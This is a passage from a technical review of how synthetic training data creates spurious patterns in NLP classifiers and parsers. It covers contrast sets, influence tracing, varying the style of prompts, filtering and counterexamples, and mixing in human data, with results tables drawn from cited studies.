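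For text-to-SQL, a contrast set could contain "How many people live in Mississippi?" and "How many cities are in Mississippi?" In a database that stores each state's population but not its number of cities, only the second question needs the counting operator. A parser that always counts after "how many" gets half of these items right, but its consistency is zero. HANS, described earlier, has a similar purpose but uses sentence pairs built from templates, while a contrast set usually starts from items in an existing test set.

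Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used such edits to check what a high partial-input score implies. Their RoBERTa model scored 70% on SNLI with only the second sentence and 91% with both. They selected items that a simple model could already solve, either from the second sentence alone or from word sequences, and rewrote the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one item, the second sentence describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The original first sentence describes her walking the ox in a green field, and the edited one describes her riding it through the Sahara. A model that ignored the first sentence would give the same answer after the edit, when it is no longer correct.

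| Original label → new label | Correct after the edit |
|---|---|
| Entailment → neutral | 76% |
| Entailment → contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral → entailment | 42% |
| Neutral → contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction → entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction → neutral | 78% |

The model was clearly using the first sentence in most cases, even though its training data contained strong clues in the second. A classifier based only on word sequences got 16% of the edited SNLI items right, so the edits did not introduce easy new clues. But the model got more than half of the items that changed from neutral to entailment wrong. Each row has only 50 items, though that score would be low even at the top of its margin of error. The clues may therefore still have affected some kinds of judgement.

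A developer can test whether synthetic data caused such failures by giving the same contrast set to a model trained only on real data and to one trained with synthetic data added. If the second model does worse only where the copied pattern suggests the wrong answer, it has probably come to rely on the pattern. The edits used to make the contrast set have to target a known or suspected pattern, and people have to check the new labels.

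### Tracing predictions to training examples

Some methods work backwards from a wrong answer to the training examples that may have caused it. The simplest looks for similar training items, but a similar item may have had no effect on the answer. Influence functions instead estimate how the loss on a test item would change if one of the n training examples were absent:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

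Each ∇L is a gradient, which describes how small changes in the model's parameters would affect the loss on that item. H describes the curvature of the average training loss. A positive result means the training example improved the model's performance on the test item, and a negative result means it worsened it.

The estimate assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped region of the loss, which is often untrue of large neural networks. H is also too large to compute exactly for a language model, so researchers approximate it. The examples ranked highest are therefore only candidates, and checking them means retraining the model without them.

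If 4,000 synthetic examples contain the same pattern, removing one changes almost nothing, because the model can still learn the pattern from the other 3,999. Each example's influence may therefore be negligible even if the group causes the error. A developer can add up the influence estimates for the group, then retrain the model without those examples and, for comparison, without an equal number of other synthetic examples, using several random seeds for each. If the error consistently disappears only when the group is removed, the pattern is probably the cause.

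### Choosing a test

A developer can run the first four tests in this table before training the final model.

| Test | What it needs | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial input | Labelled data and a simple classifier | Part of the input is enough to predict the label | That a model with the full input ignores the rest, or that the data have no other clues |
| Association test | Labelled data and a list of patterns | A pattern goes with a label more often than chance would explain | That the link is misleading, or that a model uses it |
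| Real-or-synthetic classifier | Real and synthetic text, without labels | The two differ, and in what way | That the difference matters, or that faithfully copied patterns are harmless |
| Similarity score | Real and synthetic text, and a way to compare them | The synthetic text is close to the real text | Wrong or missing labels, or the benefit of adding the data |
| Five kinds of prompt | A model, and knowledge of its training templates | Answers depend on sentence form | The cause, if the model's own answers define the groups or it has memorised the facts |
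| Contrast set | A model and hand-checked edits | The model follows or resists a particular pattern | Reliance on patterns that the edits don't target |
| Tracing to training examples | The model's parameters and training data, and the means to retrain | Which examples may have caused an error | The cause, without retraining |

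## Changing the synthetic data to protect transfer

A developer who finds a pattern that predicts the label can weaken that correlation in several ways. In the earlier case, a syntactic template occurred in 400 examples, 260 positive and 140 negative. Deleting 120 of the positive examples would make the template equally common in both classes. So would adding 120 negative examples that contain the template, or rewording 120 positive ones to remove it. Deletion wastes data, while the other two methods can introduce wrong labels.

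Rewording examples without regard to their label helps less. If a random half of the 400 examples lose the template, about 130 positive and 70 negative ones keep it, so 65% of the examples with the template are still positive. But the model must now label the other 200 without the template's help.

### Style and topic in the prompt

The simplest change is to the generator's instructions. *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this on intent classification, the task of deciding what a chatbot's user wants. For example, "Can I change my flight?" expresses the intent to change a booking. The paper used SGD, a public collection of dialogues by trained crowdworkers, and EIC, a private collection from a working trip-planning assistant.

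GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training dialogues from definitions of the intents, without any real messages. The prompts could include topic attributes, such as a destination or the number of travellers, and a style attribute, such as formal questions, keywords, slang or aggressive demands. If every intent appears in many styles, a message's style doesn't identify its intent. A stronger model then removed messages that didn't seem to match their intent, about 9% for EIC and 7% for SGD.

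The table compares the accuracy of two small classifiers trained on human or synthetic data.

| Classifier | Test set | Human data | Synthetic data | Synthetic as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | EIC | 84.3 | 76.5 | 91% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | SGD | 87.5 | 81.7 | 93% |
| DistilRoBERTa | EIC | 85.1 | 73.5 | 86% |
| DistilRoBERTa | SGD | 92.8 | 83.2 | 90% |

On macro-F1, which counts every intent equally, Llama did better on EIC with synthetic data (0.788 against 0.728). Four of EIC's intents have fewer than 35 human training examples each, and the generator could supply more.

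To separate the effects of style and topic, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues generated 1,000 dialogues with each kind of prompt. These are the accuracies:

| Attributes in the prompt | EIC, Llama | EIC, DistilRoBERTa | SGD, Llama | SGD, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 63.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Topic | 71.5 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Style | 75.1 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Both | 72.2 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |

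Varying the style helped in all four cases. Varying the topic helped Llama but hurt DistilRoBERTa, and adding topic variation to style variation lowered accuracy in three of the four. A general measure of variety would not have predicted these results. On EIC, the topic-only data scored as more varied than the data with no attributes, but DistilRoBERTa did worse with it.

Style made more difference on EIC, whose users come from many regions and backgrounds, than on SGD. But the study tested each classifier only on the dataset whose intents it had learned, not on an outside corpus. It therefore shows that varied style helps on real messages the generator had not seen, but not that the same classifier would do well with two different groups of users.

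### Synthetic data for only some labels

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues also show that a classifier can use a generator's style as a shortcut. They kept synthetic data for two intents and gave the others equal amounts of human data. Average F1 on the two intents fell from 0.84 with entirely synthetic training data to 0.38 with this mixture. The classifier had probably learned that model-written text meant one of those two intents, so it assigned real users' messages to the others. It can't use that clue when every intent has synthetic data.

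*Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) warns of the same problem when developers use generated text to fill out a rare class. The study of the word "look" described earlier did this. Developers can avoid the problem by adding synthetic examples to every class in the same proportion, or by discarding some real examples of common classes instead. Varied styles might also help, and repeating the mixed experiment with them would show how much.

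### Restyling finished text

Another option is to generate plain text and restyle it afterwards. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues had a language model reword real users' messages, then trained restyling models to turn the rewordings back into the originals. One kind of restyling model learned a general human style, while the other also saw earlier messages from the same user and imitated their style.

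Restyling by a T5 model raised the Llama classifier's accuracy on EIC from 66.0% to 70.7% with the general style and to 69.0% with the imitated style. It lowered DistilRoBERTa's accuracy from 63.4% to 60.4% and 63.0%, respectively. Style instructions in the original prompt worked better than restyling in all but one comparison. Part of the problem with restyling is that it can change a message's meaning, as one restyler did in 7.4% of its messages.

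Restyling towards one corpus can also recreate the original problem for another. EIC's sentences average under six words and vary widely in length, while SGD's are longer and more uniform. A restyler trained on EIC makes the synthetic data more like EIC, which doesn't help people who write like SGD's crowdworkers. If EIC's users tend to phrase some requests in a particular way, the restyler may also copy the link between those requests and that phrasing.

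The gain on EIC did not require a close match. A restyler trained on generic edits, such as changes of tense, gave higher accuracy with both classifiers than any of the four restylers trained on EIC's own messages. On SGD, some of the tailored restylers did better than the generic one.

### Rewriting questions in many ways

The best evidence about outside corpora comes from text-to-SQL. Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation*, had ChatGPT rewrite Spider's training questions but kept the correct SQL queries. Their seven instructions included hiding unnecessary details, using simpler words, paraphrasing, and expressing the question in a different way. For example, a long request for the number of American Airlines routes with destinations in Italy became "How many routes does American Airlines have that fly to Italy?"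 The rewrites roughly doubled the training set and cost about $7.50. Of the 100 rewrites they checked, 6 were wrong.

Shorter questions mention fewer columns, so a parser can't find the answer by matching names as often. The table gives execution accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter T5 parser. KaggleDBQA contains questions about real databases, written by people who had seen descriptions of the columns but not the database design.

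| Added to Spider | Spider | GeoQuery | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.4 | 54.4 | 27.3 |
| Details deleted | 74.7 | 56.0 | 28.7 |
| Words substituted | 75.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 |
| Whole question rewritten | 75.0 | 53.8 | 27.4 |
| Paraphrases | 75.3 | 41.8 | 25.9 |
| All of the above | 75.3 | 60.4 | 30.3 |
| "Express in a different way" only | 74.4 | 40.7 | 29.2 |

Paraphrases and the full mixture each raised the Spider score by 0.9 points, but paraphrases lowered the GeoQuery score by 12.6 points, while the full mixture raised it by 6.0. The Spider score alone would not have revealed this difference. Saparina and Lapata found that ChatGPT's paraphrases usually kept the details and structure of the original, so they mostly added more questions in Spider's style.

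The last two rows add the same amount of data from the same generator, so quantity doesn't explain the 19.7-point difference on GeoQuery. The test set has only 182 questions, but a difference of 36 is far too large to result from the choice of questions. The 6-point gain over Spider alone is 11 questions, or about 1.6 standard errors. It is more believable because two other parsers also improved on both outside corpora, by 2.3 to 6.0 points, while their Spider scores stayed the same. The narrow rewrites did little harm on KaggleDBQA, so the damage depends on the outside corpus.

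The comparison of RingSQL prompts with and without Spider examples, described earlier, supports the same conclusion. Varied rewrites may help newer models less, since fine-tuning hardly changed the accuracy of some recent coding models in experiments by Rafiei and colleagues.

### Content from other documents

*SYNTHESIZRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) changes the content of the examples, which rewriting leaves the same. It uses 50 to 100 labelled examples per class as search queries, retrieves related documents from a large collection, and has a language model turn each document into a new example with the required label. A product description might become a negative review. Because every prompt contains different facts, the generator is less likely to repeat the same few phrases for each label.

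In 8,000 synthetic product reviews, ordinary prompting with 32 examples produced the names of 480 different organisations and the retrieval method 2,718. An equal number of real reviews contained 3,943. The gain in accuracy was much smaller. These are averages over six classification tasks:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The labelled seed examples alone | 80.3 |
| Synthetic, ordinary prompts | 80.1 |
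| Synthetic, with retrieved documents | 81.4 |
| Full real training set | 89.4 |

The retrieved documents also made it harder to get the labels right. A classifier trained on real product reviews assigned the intended category to 72% of the retrieval-based reviews and 88% of the ordinary synthetic reviews. Yet a model trained on the retrieval-based reviews was more accurate on real reviews than one trained on the ordinary synthetic reviews (72.4% against 68.6%). The ordinary synthetic reviews were probably too easy to label, like the "overly label-obvious" text described earlier.

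Changing the document collection changes what the synthetic data imitate. When Divekar and Durrett replaced US and European news with regional news, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 84.2% on topic classification and from 78.8% to 72.0% on political bias detection. The second drop amounts to only about four of the 65 test articles. Choosing documents at random reduced topic classification accuracy to 35.6%, presumably because a random article was usually about a different topic from the label it was paired with.

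The trained models were tested only on each task's own test set. To find out whether wider content helps transfer, a developer could retrieve from several collections and test on a corpus unrelated to any of them.

In the later intent experiments, varied topics could even lower accuracy. *AQuilt* (2025) points out that questions for closed-book tests must make sense without the source document. Despite explicit instructions, DeepSeek-V3, a strong model, often wrote questions that depended on the document, which made the data less relevant to the task. *AQuilt* filtered these questions out.

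### Filtering out examples whose patterns predict the label

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, turned the z test from the previous section into a filter. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI and had it write new sentence pairs, then built the training set in batches:

1. Measure how strongly each feature predicts each label in the pairs accepted so far. The features include single words, word pairs, sentence length, word overlap, and the predictions of a model that sees only the second sentence.
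2. List the features with the highest z values for each label.
3. Reject pairs in the next batch that contain these features, accept the rest, and repeat.

The filter rejected about 85% of the synthetic pairs. It always lists the features with the highest z values, even if those values are low, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how biased the pairs were. To waste fewer pairs, Wu and colleagues also trained the generator to avoid these features. For words that formed a biased feature, they replaced the usual loss of −log p with −log(1 − p), which makes those words less probable.

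They trained BERT on the results and tested it on SNLI and on SNLI-hard, the part of SNLI's test set that a model can't solve from the second sentence alone. The scores are averages over five runs.

| Training data | SNLI | SNLI-hard |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.5 | 80.3 |
| SNLI plus filtered synthetic pairs | 90.7 | 81.8 |
| Filtered SNLI plus filtered synthetic pairs | 88.1 | 82.8 |

Filtering both sources gave the best score on the hard items and the worst on the full test set. The in-domain score should fall if some of it came from clues that the filter removed, but a lower score could also mean that the filter removed useful examples. A word like "amazing", for instance, predicts sentiment because of what it means.

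The debiased data also raised scores on HANS by up to 13.3 points and on a set of deliberately tricky tests by up to 4.2 points on average. These tests target known weaknesses, so gains on them are weaker evidence of transfer than gains on ordinary text from another corpus would be.

Wu and colleagues also warn that adding unfiltered output from their generator would strengthen the misleading associations. Zhang and Pavlick tested trained models and mostly did not find such an effect. The results are compatible because Zhang and Pavlick looked at word overlap, while Wu and colleagues looked at thousands of features.

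A filter can only remove patterns that someone has listed. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose them. The model reads small batches of training examples without their labels and, for each pattern it finds, writes a short program that checks whether a text contains that pattern. A developer could run these programs on the synthetic data and filter on the patterns that predict the label.

### Adding counterexamples

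*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) added examples in which a misleading phrase has a different label, instead of deleting the examples that contain it. In SNLI, all 1,784 second sentences containing "nobody is" contradict the first sentence. A language model made small changes to the first sentence of such pairs so that the label changed, and left the second sentence alone. The same model and a second one then checked the new pairs, and only those approved unanimously were kept. The selected phrases then appeared equally often with the old and new labels.

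Training on these pairs alone could make a model less accurate on ordinary SNLI items. Each pass through the data therefore combined 29,262 original and edited pairs with an equal number of SNLI pairs, newly selected each time. The model got both the original and the edited version right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI was 88.4%, compared with 89.4% for the original model.

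The test pairs came from the same editing process as the training pairs, so some of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that process. The model might even learn to treat an edited first sentence as a new clue that the usual label is wrong. The experiment used only SNLI. Testing the same model on human-edited pairs or on another corpus would show how much of the gain is real.

### Unlearning a format

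When retraining is too expensive, a developer can try unlearning, which trains the finished model further to make chosen outputs less probable, much as Wu and colleagues did with their generator. In *Unveiling the Flaws* (2024), Chen and colleagues applied unlearning to language models trained on synthetic question-answer pairs. The uniform format of the pairs had made the models worse at following instructions. Unlearning reversed this decline without lowering their benchmark scores.

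That repair is useful, but following instructions is a different ability from doing the same task on an outside corpus, so the result doesn't show that unlearning would restore accuracy on questions in another style. For a developer who can retrain, varying the style of the synthetic pairs is more direct because the model no longer has a single format to copy. Yandex's team did this to get rid of the extra dates.

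### Mixing in human data

How much human data a training set needs depends on where the model will be used. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, kept the size of the training set fixed and replaced more and more of its human examples with synthetic ones from GPT-3.5. They did this for eight datasets in fact verification (deciding whether a text supports a claim) and question answering. On almost all of them, accuracy fell little until 90% of the data were synthetic, then steeply over the last 10%. These are the BLEU scores for question answering with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model:

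| Test set | All human | 90% synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 47.9 | 44.5 | 18.2 |
| FairytaleQA | 39.3 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| QAConv | 35.1 | 34.8 | 30.2 |
| ROPES | 67.0 | 71.0 | 62.1 |

Including only 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 was enough to improve reliably on purely synthetic data. On WANLI, a natural language inference dataset, matching the benefit of 200 more human examples would have taken an estimated 17,000 more synthetic ones.

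In these tests the human examples came from the same dataset as the test items, so the model could learn that dataset's conventions from them as well as the task. For example, the synthetic answers were longer than the human ones, and a few human examples might be enough for the model to learn the expected length. Answer length can't be the whole explanation, because the steep drop also occurred in fact verification, where the answer is only a label.

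Ashok and May also trained on two fact-verification datasets and tested on a third. Here the decline was steady:

| Test set | 0% synthetic | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WANLI | 70.0 | 67.6 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 64.4 |
| FEVER | 83.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 76.0 |
| SciFact | 71.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 64.4 |

Replacing the last quarter of the human data lowered scores by 0.5 to 2.9 points, about as much as replacing the first quarter. Ashok and May conclude that a little human data is unusually valuable only when it comes from the dataset used for testing. Someone who saw only the in-domain results might replace 90% of the human data and expect almost no loss, but on an outside corpus they would see most of the loss that comes from replacing all of it.

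The outside results also show that human data were better for reasons other than quirks shared by one dataset's training and test items. They don't show that adding synthetic data is harmful, because every synthetic example replaced a human one. The four-cell comparison keeps all the real data, so it tests the effect of adding synthetic data.

The source of the human examples therefore matters more for transfer than whether they make up 2% or 10% of the data. Examples from the imitated corpus may mainly raise the in-domain score. A small annotation budget is probably better spent on questions from the people who will use the model.

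### Which remedy to try first

If the outside score has fallen, the developer should first go back to the model trained without the synthetic data, so that users don't get worse results in the meantime. The developer should then check whether some labels have far more synthetic examples than others, since correcting that needs no new data. If tests have found a misleading pattern, the next step is to add counterexamples, or to filter the data if correct counterexamples are hard to write. If they haven't found one, the developer can regenerate the data with many styles in the prompt. In translation, tagging the synthetic sentences is worth trying before any of these steps, because it takes little work and has prevented most of the loss. Unlearning is for models that the developer can't afford to retrain.

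If the in-domain gain simply didn't carry over, the remedy depends on which out-of-domain items failed to improve. If the synthetic data lacks their structures or subjects, rewording won't add them, so the developer should label real questions, as GRANNO does, or draw content from more sources. If the data already covers their meanings, the developer should first try rewriting the questions with several different instructions rather than a single paraphrasing prompt.

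If scores have risen both in domain and outside it, but more in domain, the synthetic data are already helping outside users and the developer can keep the data. The developer can start improving them by varying the style of the next batch and collecting some examples from the intended users. Heavy filtering should come last because it may remove examples that produced the outside gain.
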